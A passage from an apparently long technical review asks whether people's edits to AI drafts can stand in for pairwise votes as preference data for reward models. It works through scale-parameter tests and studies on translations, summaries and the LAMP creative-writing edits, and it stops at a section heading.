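Careless answers look like weak preferences, which makes it hard to compare the weights behind votes with the weights behind edits. If voters skim, their votes drift towards 50–50, and a model fitted to those votes gives every attribute a smaller weight. *The Role of the Scale Parameter* (Swait and Louviere, 1993) points out that in logit models, the family that includes Bradley–Terry, the scale of the scores shrinks as random error grows, so weights from two data sets can differ in size even when the underlying tastes are identical. The paper proposes a test that allows for this difference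 in scale.

Take emails that vary in two ways: some contain a deadline, and some are short. The chance that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\mu\,(\beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2)\big)$$

Here $d_1$ is 1 if only $y_1$ has a deadline, −1 if only $y_2$ has one, and 0 otherwise, and $d_2$ does the same for being short. The $\beta$s are the tastes and $\mu$ is the scale. Suppose researchers collect 200 votes on pairs that differ only in the deadline and 200 on pairs that differ only in length, and then find equal numbers of edit pairs of each kind in a log. The table shows the votes and two logs they might find:

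| Data | Version with a deadline wins | Short version wins | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 73% | 62% | 1.0 and 0.5 |
| Edit log A | 88% | 73% | 2.0 and 1.0 |
| Edit log B | 62% | 73% | 0.5 and 1.0 |

Both weights in log A are twice as large as in the votes, so the edits reflect the same tastes with less noise. In log B the order of importance is reversed, so rescaling the weights can't make them match those in the votes.

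To run the test, the researchers fit the data twice. The first fit gives votes and edits separate weights, which takes four numbers. The second makes them share $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, sets $\mu$ to 1 for votes and leaves it free for edits, which takes three. They then compute

$$LR = -2\,(\ell_{\text{shared}} - \ell_{\text{separate}})$$

where each $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to all the data. If the tastes really are the same, $LR$ will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For log A it is close to zero. For log B, the best shared weights treat the deadline and brevity as equally important and predict 67.5% everywhere, and $LR$ is about 11, so the researchers would conclude that the tastes differ. With only 50 pairs of each kind, the same percentages would give about 2.8, and the difference would go undetected.

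If the data pass the first test, a second test fixes $\mu$ at 1 for edits too and checks whether the scales also match. If the data fail the first test, the scales can't be cleanly compared. *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* reports such a failure for participants in South Africa and Zimbabwe, with a test statistic of 44.47, so the researchers analysed the two countries separately.

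A developer whose edits and votes pass the first test could pool them by adding one number to account for the difference in scale, much like the separate reliability constants in Jeon and colleagues' framework. A difference in scale alone would not change which output gets the highest score. A failed test is harder to interpret. The user who finds cutting easier than adding would fail it because their edits favor short emails more than their votes do, even though their values are the same. The test also needs at least two attributes, since a difference in a single weight could always be a difference in scale. It doesn't work for an attribute that people edit in only one direction, because the estimated weight would be infinite.

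### Ratings and votes on the same outputs

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) compared votes with ratings, another explicit format for feedback, in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They used 800 machine translations of TED talks from German into English, in 400 pairs chosen to be similar in length but as different as possible in quality. Sixteen university students rated single translations on a 5-point scale, and 14 others voted for one translation in a pair or stated no preference. Some items appeared twice to check whether each person answered consistently.

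The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

| Agreement | 5-point ratings | Pairwise votes |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between people, after adjusting for harsh and lenient raters | 0.28 | – |
| Between the most self-consistent people | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Of people with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |

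Before any adjustment, the two formats were equally unreliable: people seemed more consistent with themselves when voting, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) uses the third row to argue that ratings are more reliable, and criticizes well-known work on learning from votes for never checking how reliable the votes were. The criticism is fair, but the third row includes only 8 of the 16 raters and 5 of the 14 voters, with a different cutoff for each group. It shows that discarding inconsistent people improves reliability, but it is weak evidence that one format is better.

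Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on votes. The ratings model's scores had a correlation of 0.22 with closeness to human reference translations, against 0.13 for the votes model. Reinforcement learning with the ratings model raised the translation system's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 27.0 to 28.1, while the votes model raised it to 27.8. Ratings also did better when the researchers replaced people with simulated feedback computed from the references, so human error does not explain the advantage. A rating may give a model more information to learn from. The low reliability of votes later encouraged other researchers to try translators' post-edits as preferences instead.

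*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings with votes on answers from Alpaca 7B, a small assistant model. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, voted between pairs of answers, with "equal" as an option. The researchers turned the ratings into votes by counting the higher-rated answer as the winner. On 500 pairs, the two formats gave the same result only 40.6% of the time. Two unrelated sets of labels with the same shares of wins and ties would have matched about 33% of the time.

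Ties account for most of the disagreement between the two formats. On 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Both produced a winner on 41.5% of pairs, and in about a third of those the winners differed. Reversals therefore made up 14% of all pairs, which is far less alarming than the 60% disagreement emphasised in the paper.

Some of this disagreement would have arisen even if the format had stayed the same. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one person's vote matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, ratings and votes agree 63.1% of the time. The comparison is rough because the researchers built the two sets of labels differently, but it suggests that switching from votes to ratings may change the labels little more than switching annotators does.

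Annotators' explanations don't settle whether the format itself had an effect. According to the paper's abstract, people gave higher ratings to denser answers but preferred accurate ones when voting, which is what the prominence effect would predict if accuracy matters most. But in one of the paper's worked examples, voters liked an answer for its density, while raters marked it down for the same reason.

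In a further experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its votes, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. People compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model. By human votes, a randomly chosen Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's picks 39.2% and the vote model's picks 45.1%. By human ratings, the ratings model's picks improved on random choice by 5.0 points and the vote model's by 4.3. A developer who evaluates with votes would therefore choose the model trained on votes, while one who evaluates with ratings would have no real basis for choosing, because 0.7 points is about four instructions out of 553.

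### Training the voter and rewording the question

Votes can also shift while the format stays the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people vote between two short paths of a vehicle on a grid. They first taught everyone the same scoring rules, such as losing a point for each move and gaining 50 for reaching the goal. Everyone therefore had the same standard for a good path, and only the way they turned it into votes could vary.

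There are at least two sensible ways to compare paths. One is to add up the points each path earns. The other is to consider how far each path departs from the best possible decisions, which researchers call its regret. A path that collects a few coins while driving away from the goal can earn more points than another path and still have higher regret.

In one experiment, the researchers displayed either the points or the regret next to each path, without telling people to use the figure. Votes moved towards the displayed measure in both groups, which had about 40 people each. In another, they taught people to calculate one of the measures and had them practise voting by it, and votes again moved strongly in the intended direction. When they then voted in a new game with different rules, those who had learned to add up points still did so. Training in regret had no detectable effect in the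 new game, perhaps because the calculation tired people out, or because untrained people already voted largely by regret.

Rewording the question had smaller effects. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved votes significantly towards adding up points, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not move them significantly towards regret. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where each path was likely to lead. This moved votes significantly towards regret, which the researchers had not intended, and the effect they wanted was not significant.

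The training and rewording experiments had only 9 or 10 people per group. The statistical tests also treated votes as independent even though each person cast up to 50, so the results are probably less certain than the p-values suggest. The experiments also used paths on a grid, which have little in common with emails. Still, the finding that training changes votes more than wording does is plausible for text too, and it matters because annotators usually work from detailed guidelines. An annotator trained to check facts and a tenant trying to get a boiler fixed could disagree about a draft even if they had the same values. Asking annotators "Which would you send?" might bring votes closer to edits, but this evidence suggests that changing the question alone may not do much.

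A reward model doesn't always learn better from votes that fit its assumptions more closely. People trained to add up points produced votes that closely matched the model's assumed formula, but the reward model trained on those votes did worse than one trained on votes from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which people changed their answers when they believed an AI system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. Annotators know their votes will be used to train AI, so this effect could be stronger for votes than for edits.

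### What to compare edits with

Nobody should expect edits to match votes perfectly, since explicit formats disagree with each other and people disagree with themselves. Suppose most people prefer one version in every pair, and each voter picks it 80% of the time. Two voters then agree on 68% of pairs ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). Edits that always matched the majority would agree with a single vote on only 80% of pairs, and edits as error-prone as a voter would agree on 68%. If a study reported only the 68% agreement, edits would look poor even though they were as good as another vote.

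Researchers therefore need a second set of votes on the same pairs, and they can't use the agreement rate from another data set. Voters in Kreutzer and colleagues' study found similar translations the hardest to compare, and agreement was low even though the researchers had picked pairs that differed widely in quality. An edited email may differ from its draft by only a few words, so votes on edit pairs could be even noisier.

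It would also be useful to collect ratings of the same texts and compare them with the votes. If edits differ from votes no more than ratings do, and no more consistently in one direction, then a developer who would accept ratings in place of votes has little reason to reject edits because they disagree with votes.

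## Whether other people vote for the edited version

The agreement test works best when voters don't know which version was edited, since they may otherwise assume that the edit is an improvement. Two of the studies below, one on summaries and one on creative writing, hid this from voters.

### Small edits to summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran the test as a side experiment in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI paper on training models with votes. The task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Paid labelers voted on 64,832 pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained reward models on these votes.

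The researchers also had labelers make minimal edits to improve summaries, some written by a language model and others by the people who wrote the posts. Different labelers then voted between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which, and they preferred the edited one 84.1% of the time. The reward models, which were trained only on votes, scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time with 1.3 billion parameters and 82.8% with 6.7 billion.

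The paper's appendix has slightly different totals, and separates edits that shortened a summary from edits that lengthened it:

| Who prefers the edited summary | Shortening edits | Lengthening edits | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 76.2% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 63.6% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 66.0% | 89.2% | 83.7% |

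For shortening edits, the main text has 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the larger model.

Many of the edits changed only a word or two. In one summary, a labeler changed "loved" to "liked" in a sentence about what a girl had told the writer, and the reward model's score rose by 0.82. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that rise predicts that 69% of voters would prefer the edited version. The model also made mistakes. In a story about a friend who smashed the writer's phone, a labeler changed the loss of "a good friend" to the loss of a good phone. The score fell by 0.64, which predicts that only 35% of voters would prefer the correction.

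The totals suggest that what reward models learn from votes also applies to edits. The models had trained on pairs of summaries that mostly differed throughout, but they still favored small improvements almost as often as people did. However, much of this success could come from a preference for longer summaries. The figures in the table imply that about three-quarters of the edits made the summary longer, so always choosing the longer summary would have picked the edited version about 76% of the time. The larger reward model picked it only seven or eight percentage points more often than that.

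The preference for length comes from the votes. When labelers compared two summaries from the same 6.7-billion-parameter model, they chose the longer one 57% of the time, perhaps because it covered more of the post. The larger reward model chose the longer one slightly more often, 60% of the time. It chose a post's title over the same title pasted twice only 58% of the time, so padding could also raise its scores.

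The reward model would therefore have looked worse if more of the edits had been cuts. The rates in the table imply that if half had been cuts, people would have preferred the edited version 82% of the time and the larger model would have preferred it 78% of the time, a gap of about five points instead of two. This matters for deployed tools because users who find cutting easier than adding will mostly make cuts, the kind of edit the reward model judged worst.

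Similar totals can also hide disagreement about individual edits. The larger reward model and the human voter chose the same summary in 76.7% of pairs. Had each chosen independently, at the rates in the table, they would have agreed on about 74%. For lengthening edits, the observed agreement was 80.2%, which is what independent choices would give. When a voter rejected a longer summary, then, the reward model's preference gave almost no hint of it. Perhaps the model missed what those voters disliked, or perhaps the votes were slips that no model could have predicted. (The comparison is approximate, because the agreement figures leave out pairs on which the voter was unsure.)

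Two features of this experiment probably raised the human figure. First, the labelers edited on instruction, and the researchers had trained editors and voters to judge summaries by the same criteria, above all whether a summary captured the essence of the post. Someone editing a summary for their own use has no such guidelines and may want something the voters were trained to mark down. Second, the summaries came from small models from 2020 or casual forum users, and many had faults that a labeler could fix in a few words. Current models make fewer such mistakes, so more of the edits to their output are likely to be matters of taste, on which outsiders would agree less.

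### Professional edits to AI prose

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, tested more extensive edits to text from more recent models. They hired 18 people with formal training in creative writing to edit paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. They named the collection LAMP, for "Language model Authored, Manually Polished". LAMP had 1,057 paragraphs in the 2024 paper and 1,282 in the version they used to train reward models in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025).

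To get realistic requests, the researchers took paragraphs from publications such as *The New Yorker* and had GPT-4o turn each into a writing instruction. One of the three models then responded to each instruction, in about 205 words on average. About four-fifths of the material was literary fiction, and the rest was travel and food writing, personal essays and advice.

Eight writers had first edited 200 paragraphs and named the faults in their own words. The researchers grouped their 50 labels into seven categories. The 18 writers then highlighted passages, rewrote or deleted them, and chose one of these categories for each fault. They could make as many edits as they liked and earned $100 for each batch of 25 paragraphs. They made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph. The most common complaints were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary exposition (18%) and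 cliché (17%). Deletions were more than twice as common as insertions, whereas most edits to the summaries added text.

The writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing it. After adjusting for harsh and lenient scorers, the correlation between the first score and edit distance was only −0.31. Writers tended to edit paragraphs more when they scored them lower, but edit distance was a poor guide to the score.

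For the ranking study, 12 of the 18 writers returned to rank three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the original, one edited by another writer, and one edited by a language model. The versions appeared in random order without labels, and nobody ranked a paragraph they had already seen. Three writers ranked each set, for a total of 600 rankings. The writer-edited version came first in 65% of them, and the original came last in 60%.

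The shares and the average ranks (about 1.5 for the edited version and 2.5 for the original) imply that the edited version beat the original in between 76% and 85% of rankings. The paper doesn't report this rate directly.

A preference for recognisably human writing probably doesn't fully explain the judges' rankings, because the versions edited by language models contained no human wording and still had an average rank of 1.99, clearly better than the originals. In half of the sets, the language model had rewritten passages that a writer had marked as faulty, and in the other half it had found the passages itself. The average rank was the same in both, so knowing where a professional saw a fault didn't help the model. Much of the value of a writer's edit therefore probably lies in the replacement wording.

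The judges agreed less than the reported score suggests. Chakrabarty and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.505, where 1 is perfect agreement, and call it moderate. But three judges ranking at random would average 0.33, and a W of 0.505 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.26 between two judges' rankings.

These judges were also unusually sympathetic to the edits, because they had learned the same seven categories as the editors and had spent weeks removing clichés and purple prose themselves. The study shows trained writers prefer each other's edits to AI drafts, but ordinary readers might care less about clichés, or even enjoy the ornate sentences the writers cut.

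### Essays, debates and translations

In other studies, outsiders judged revisions to human-written text. *Annotation and Classification of Sentence-level Revision Improvement* (Afrin and Litman, 2019) used 940 revised sentences from essays that 60 non-expert writers had drafted and redrafted. Seven crowd workers labeled each revision "better" or "not better", which included revisions that did harm or had no real effect. The majority chose "better" for 83.4% of the sentences.

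The crowd workers knew which sentence was the revision. Afrin and Litman admit that this could bias the answers, but they wanted to imitate teachers, who know which draft is which. On the other hand, counting neutral changes as "not better" lowers the revision's rate compared with a forced vote. The workers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they split four to three on a fifth of the sentences. Taking the majority of seven votes hides much of this disagreement, so a single worker would probably have favored the revision less than 83.4% of the time.

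The highest rate comes from Kialo, a debate website where users suggest edits to each other's claims and moderators accept or reject them. In *Learning From Revisions*, Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth (2021) sampled 315 accepted revisions, and two of the three researchers judged whether each one had improved the claim. They agreed that 292 (93%) improved the claim, 8 made no difference and 6 made it worse. They disagreed about the other 9.

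The 93% figure is hard to compare with the others. The judges were testing their own hypothesis that revisions improve claims, and the paper describes no blinding. Moderators had already removed edits they disliked, and the researchers had filtered out revisions that substantially changed a claim's meaning. The remaining edits clarified a claim, corrected its language, or added or repaired a link to a source, and few people would object to any of these. No moderator screens a log of private edits, so its rate would almost certainly be lower.

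Translation researchers have studied post-edits for much longer, but they usually ask for ratings instead of votes. *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Freitag and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition at WMT, an annual machine translation conference, between systems that correct machine translations automatically. Human raters scored the systems' corrections, the uncorrected translations and professional translators' post-edits. From English to Chinese, the post-edits scored significantly better than both competing systems' corrections, which scored significantly better than the uncorrected translations. From English to German, the best system's corrections did not score significantly worse than the post-edits.

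An average can't show how often a post-edit beats the original, because a few large improvements could outweigh many edits that had no effect or made the translation slightly worse. The original translations were also poor, needing about 0.32 edits per word in German and about 0.59 in Chinese.

Editing is riskier when the draft is already good. *Findings of the WMT 2023 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Bhattacharyya, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) reports on a later competition to edit English-to-Marathi translations, about 40% of which were almost perfect. None of the systems submitted on time improved on the originals by automatic measures, and human ratings were consistent with this. The one that edited least changed 37% of the sentences, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted to correct the translations, changed more than 90% and did far worse. These editors were machines, but a person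 told to edit a nearly perfect text could also make it worse.

The table brings together the studies with human editors:

| Study | Editors | Judges | Blind? | Sample | Result for the edited version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Paid labelers | Other labelers on the project | Yes | A small set; size not given | Preferred 84–86% of the time |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | 18 trained writers | 12 of the same writers, never on their own edits | Yes | 200 paragraphs, three rankings each | Ahead of the original in 76–85% of rankings |
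| Afrin and Litman | 60 essay writers | Seven crowd workers per sentence | No | 940 sentences | Better in 83%, by majority |
| Skitalinskaya and colleagues | Debate site users, with moderators' approval | Two of the researchers | None described | 315 claims | Better in 93% |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | Professional translators | Raters | Not described | Test sets of 1,000 sentences per language pair | Higher average ratings; no rate of wins |

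Outsiders did not vote on edits that people had made to an AI draft for their own use in any of these studies. The closest case is the essay writers, who were revising their own work, but they started from their own sentences rather than a model's.

### Edits compared with a second vote

Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other on 72% of ordinary pairs in the training data and 73% in the final evaluations. They agreed with an editor 84–86% of the time. By these figures, an edit predicts a labeler's vote better than another labeler's vote does.

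However, the pairs were different. Two summaries sampled from the same model may be about equally good, which makes the vote close to random. An editor keeps changing the text until it seems better, so an edit pair should contain a real difference even if only one word changed. Agreement on ordinary pairs ranged from about 65% for the least skilled labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most skilled labelers on the easiest. The edit pairs resembled the easy comparisons. These results give no sign that the similarity of the two texts makes votes on edit pairs noisier.

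If two labelers agree on 72% of ordinary pairs and every pair is equally hard, then always picking the majority's choice would match a single labeler's vote only about 83% of the time. The labelers' edits matched 84–86% of votes, so little of the remaining disagreement can be blamed on the editors.

How many edits made the summary worse depends on how strongly voters agree about the edit pairs, which nobody measured. At one extreme, every edit has an 85.6% chance of winning any single vote, so every edit would win with enough votes. At the other, voters never disagree, and 14.4% of the edits made the summary worse in everyone's eyes. Both would produce the same figure in the table above. A second vote on each pair would distinguish them, because two voters would agree on 75% of the pairs in the first case and 100% in the second.

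The trained writers' rate of 76–85% can't be compared with an ordinary agreement rate, because they never ranked two unedited drafts. But the difference between their rate and the labelers' fits the tasks, since a summary is right or wrong about the post, while two good writers can disagree about a paragraph of fiction without either being mistaken.

### Why an outsider may reject an edit

Someone may vote for the original version because they made a mistake, because the editor made a mistake, because the edit served a need the voter didn't know about, or because the two people have different tastes. The comments that Afrin and Litman collected from crowd workers include likely examples of the last three.

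One essay writer changed "social networking provides" to "social networkings provide". Six of the seven judges rejected the revision, and one of them pointed out the incorrect grammar. Training on the writer's error would teach a model bad English. Such edits are the easiest to find because nearly everyone votes against them, and a reward model might also detect some of them.

Another writer only added "Also" to the beginning of a sentence. The judges rejected this edit by four votes to three. One of the three who voted for it guessed that the word improved the flow of the surrounding text, which the judges couldn't see. That guess may well be right, since the word had no purpose without that text. Judges who can't see the context could also reject the tenant's Friday deadline.

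Some of these needs are so personal that a stranger couldn't judge the edit even with a full account of the situation. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited AI drafts to match their own writing style. They rated the edited versions about half a standard deviation higher than the drafts, both for closeness to their style and for usability. Of the 81 people who said how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 chose editing a draft over writing alone or using the draft unedited. A voter who has never read the editor's writing can't tell whether a text sounds like the editor, and may prefer the smoother draft.

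Opinions raise the same difficulty. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes experiments in which writers edited an AI paragraph until they felt it reflected their view on a proposition. If a writer weakens "must" to "might", an outsider can say which version is more persuasive, but not which better reflects the writer's view. The edits were also much rarer and smaller than the researchers expected, so even people asked to make a text reflect their views may accept a draft with little or no change.

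When judges disagree and more context wouldn't help, the most likely explanation is taste. One essay writer revised a sentence saying that letters take days or weeks to arrive, adding that they also risk getting lost on the way. Three judges called the revision better and four did not. One of the three thought the extra information strengthened the point. One of the four found the original clearer and would have put the addition in a separate sentence.

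Professional editors differ in the same way. In LAMP, three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the other two averaged 6.0 and 6.3. The passages they marked overlapped by a little over half. In one paragraph, all three objected to a phrase in which numbers glared at the narrator "like an unsolvable riddle". One deleted the phrase, another wrote that the numbers stared back, and the third described the numbers racing upwards. The two who rewrote the phrase called it a cliché, while the one who deleted it called it unnecessary exposition.

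The three writers' different fixes are a bigger problem for SFT than for edit pairs. All three would probably prefer any of the edited versions to the original, but SFT would train the model on one writer's fix, which the other two might have crossed out.

How often private needs and tastes matter depends on why people edit. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that researchers made substantially fewer edits to AI-generated abstracts, mainly because of qualities of the text such as readability. Frequent users of AI, and people who trusted it highly, edited AI text no differently from others. If that is typical, many edits respond to faults that a stranger could also see. But abstracts have a conventional form and a public audience, and someone writing a personal email has far more reason to want something that no outsider would choose.

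A developer can distinguish these cases by collecting a few more votes. With several votes on the same pair, the developer can see whether voters reject the edit almost unanimously or split over it. Showing some voters the surrounding text, or a sentence about the editor's goal, tests whether the edit was rejected because voters lacked context. The editor can also vote some weeks later, without being told which version is which. Editors who then reject their own edit probably made a mistake, while those who still choose it have a need or a taste that the other voters don't share.

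## Whether a model trained on edits predicts votes

The transfer test is harder to pass than the agreement test because a reward model trained on edits has to score texts that nobody edited, including pairs that differ in ways no editor had to consider. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a transfer test in 2025 using the edits in LAMP, where trained writers had rewritten AI paragraphs. Their best model predicted other trained writers' votes fairly well, but it predicted a crowd's votes no better than chance.

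### Turning edits into training data

The LAMP writers had scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing it, so every paragraph came with an edit pair and two scores. The researchers trained on 1,000 paragraphs, used 67 to choose settings and kept 215 for testing.

In the pairs version, the model reads the draft and the edited paragraph together and picks the better one. The researchers included each pair in both orders, for a total of 2,000 examples, so that the model couldn't learn to favor a position. In the scores version, the model reads one paragraph and predicts its score. This version also had 2,000 examples, and a combined version trained on all 4,000.

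Scores contain information that edit pairs lack. Suppose one writer's edits raise draft A from 3 to 7, and another's raise draft B from 5 to 8. The edit pairs show only that each draft improved. The scores also show that draft B was better than draft A. Voters usually compare two separate attempts at the same request, so scores may be closer to what they judge.

The most successful models used ModernBERT-Large, an encoder that turns text into a list of numbers instead of writing a reply. The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger language model. For some Llama versions, they added explanations of the right answer to the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these explanations, following five examples from two professional writers.

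### The test sets

Chakrabarty and colleagues combined five data sets into the Writing Quality benchmark, which has 4,729 test items. Only three of the five contain votes. In the other two, the researchers assumed that a well-known author's passage was better than an imitation of it.

| Test set | Distinct pairs | Texts compared | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 603 | An AI paragraph, a writer's edit of it and a language model's edit | Rankings by three trained writers |
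| Art or Artifice | 72 | A *New Yorker* story and three AI stories from the same prompt | Rankings by three experts |
| Style Mimic | 150 | An award-winning author's passage and a creative writing student's imitation | Assumption that the author wins |
| Synthetic Mirror | 560 | An award-winning author's passage and an AI version | Assumption that the author wins |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | Two AI responses to a creative writing request | Crowd votes |

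The distinct pairs add up to fewer than 4,729 because the benchmark includes each pair in both orders, except those from LM Arena. The second copy adds almost no information, so it shouldn't count towards the sample size.

LM Arena is a public website where people enter a request, read responses from two anonymous models and vote. The researchers started with 100,000 creative writing conversations from the site and kept those in English with a clear winner and responses of 100 to 2,000 words. They then used GPT-4o to remove requests that weren't really for creative writing.

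### Results

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the main systems. The last column is a simple average of the five sets.

| System | LAMP | Art or Artifice | Style Mimic | Synthetic Mirror | LM Arena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, pairs and scores | 72.6 | 80.6 | 67.3 | 99.8 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
| ModernBERT, scores only | 76.1 | 80.6 | 59.3 | 100.0 | 51.0 | 73.4 |
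| ModernBERT, pairs only | 71.2 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 99.5 | 46.8 | 67.7 |
| Llama, pairs and explanations | 74.9 | 80.5 | 43.0 | 100.0 | 52.8 | 70.2 |
| Llama, pairs only | 71.7 | 45.1 | 35.6 | 88.1 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| Pangram, an AI-text detector | 56.5 | 72.6 | 47.3 | 100.0 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| o3, untrained for this task | 41.4 | 85.4 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 54.2 | 68.1 | 34.0 | 90.3 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
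| GPT-4o, untrained for this task | 37.8 | 56.2 | 47.7 | 7.5 | 55.4 | 40.9 |

For the best model's result on LM Arena, the 95% confidence interval is

$$0.510 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.510 \times 0.490}{1959}} = 0.510 \pm 0.022$$

or 48.8% to 53.2%. That includes 50%, so the result is indistinguishable from chance. The sample is also large enough to rule out anything more than a slight advantage. The same calculation gives 69% to 76% for LAMP. For Art or Artifice, the margin is about nine points either way, and the true uncertainty is greater because the 72 pairs reuse only 48 stories.

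The 74.3% average therefore overstates how well edits predict votes. The average over the three sets that contain votes is 68.1%. It falls to 57% if every distinct pair in those sets is weighted equally, because most of the pairs come from LM Arena.

Even in LAMP, the reward model could have reached 72.6% without judging the quality of any particular edit. It wasn't told who had edited each paragraph, but it could have recognised which paragraphs were writer-edited, machine-edited or original. The writers' average ranks imply that always ranking them in that order, from best to worst, would match a single writer's choice on 72–75% of pairs, and it would probably match the benchmark's majority verdicts more often.

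General-purpose reward models also judge writing poorly. Skywork scores 93% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but only 54.2% on LAMP, barely above chance. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports a similar result on a benchmark of writing preferences across 51 genres, which excludes pairs that differ in grammar, factual accuracy or length. Standard reward models, which output only a score, averaged 52.7% on it. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning first reached 81.8%, so the preferences were at least partly predictable.

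### Pairs without scores

The ModernBERT model trained only on pairs is the most direct test of whether edits can replace votes, since logs of ordinary editing don't include scores. On LAMP and Style Mimic, it did about as well as the combined version. On Art or Artifice, it scored 54.2%, compared with 80.6% when the training data included scores. On LM Arena, it scored 46.8% (interval 44.6% to 49.0%), so it picked the losing response slightly more often than the winning one.

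Some of the transfer therefore seems to have come from the scores, which are explicit judgments much like ratings, so a developer who has only edits shouldn't expect results as good as the main ones reported.

The scores may not explain the whole difference on Art or Artifice, however, because the length of its stories could also have contributed. They run to 1,500 words or more, while the training paragraphs had 150 to 400, and the pairs model had to process two stories at once. It picked the human author's passage 99.5% of the time on Synthetic Mirror, but it evidently failed to do so on Art or Artifice, where half the pairs match a human's story with an AI's. Retesting the model on short extracts from the same stories would help to separate the two explanations.

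Explanations helped Llama about as much as scores helped ModernBERT. Llama's accuracy on Art or Artifice rose from 45.1% when trained on pairs alone to 80.5% when trained on pairs and explanations, though it was given no explanations during testing. Adding scores without explanations raised accuracy only to 52.0%. But Claude wrote the explanations, so some of the improvement may come from Claude's existing knowledge of writing rather than from the editors' changes.

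### Could the models be detecting AI text?

A reward model trained on edit pairs may simply learn to recognise human writing, and Pangram's results show how well that alone predicts votes. Pangram estimates whether AI wrote a text, and the researchers counted the more human-looking text as its choice. It averaged 65.0% without any training on preferences, better than Skywork or any of the untrained language models.

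Detecting AI text is enough to explain the result on Synthetic Mirror, where Pangram scored 100%. It could also explain most of the result on Art or Artifice. Each prompt has one human story and three AI stories, so three of the six pairs compare a human story with an AI one. (The paper puts the share at a quarter, which doesn't fit its own description.) *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) analysed expert evaluations of the same stories and found that the experts favored the AI story only 2.16% of the time. A system that always chose the human story and guessed on the other pairs would get about 74%. The best reward model scored higher, at 80.6%, but with so few pairs the difference could be luck.

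On LAMP, the best reward model beat Pangram by 16 points, so it had learned something that this detector doesn't measure. That could still be a subtler sign of human editing. The model's score of 67.3% on Style Mimic, which contains no AI text, suggests that it can tell two human writers apart, but nobody voted on those passages.

A follow-up experiment removed the shortcut by comparing only machine-written texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B write 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. Versions of the same two models trained on the LAMP edits produced 20 revisions of each draft. The researchers discarded revisions that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, a random revision and the highest-scoring revision, with three judging each set.

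The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. The reward model agreed with the writers on 66% of pairs overall and on 72.2% of pairs whose scores differed by more than one point. Its agreement with an individual writer was 55% when the scores were within half a point and 80% when they were more than three points apart. A large difference in score therefore predicts a writer's preference more reliably than a small one.

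This is the best evidence in the study that edits can teach a model to predict votes. Much of the agreement could have come from writers simply preferring revised text, since the draft always had the lowest score. But the highest-scoring revision also did clearly better than the random one, and the same model wrote both. The reward model had trained only on untouched and fully edited paragraphs, but when the researchers applied a writer's edits to a LAMP draft one at a time, each edit raised the median score by 0.2.

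However, the nine writers came from the same kind of creative writing program as many of the LAMP editors, so the follow-up shows transfer to new texts and new people but doesn't show transfer to people with different tastes.

### Are crowd votes too noisy to predict?

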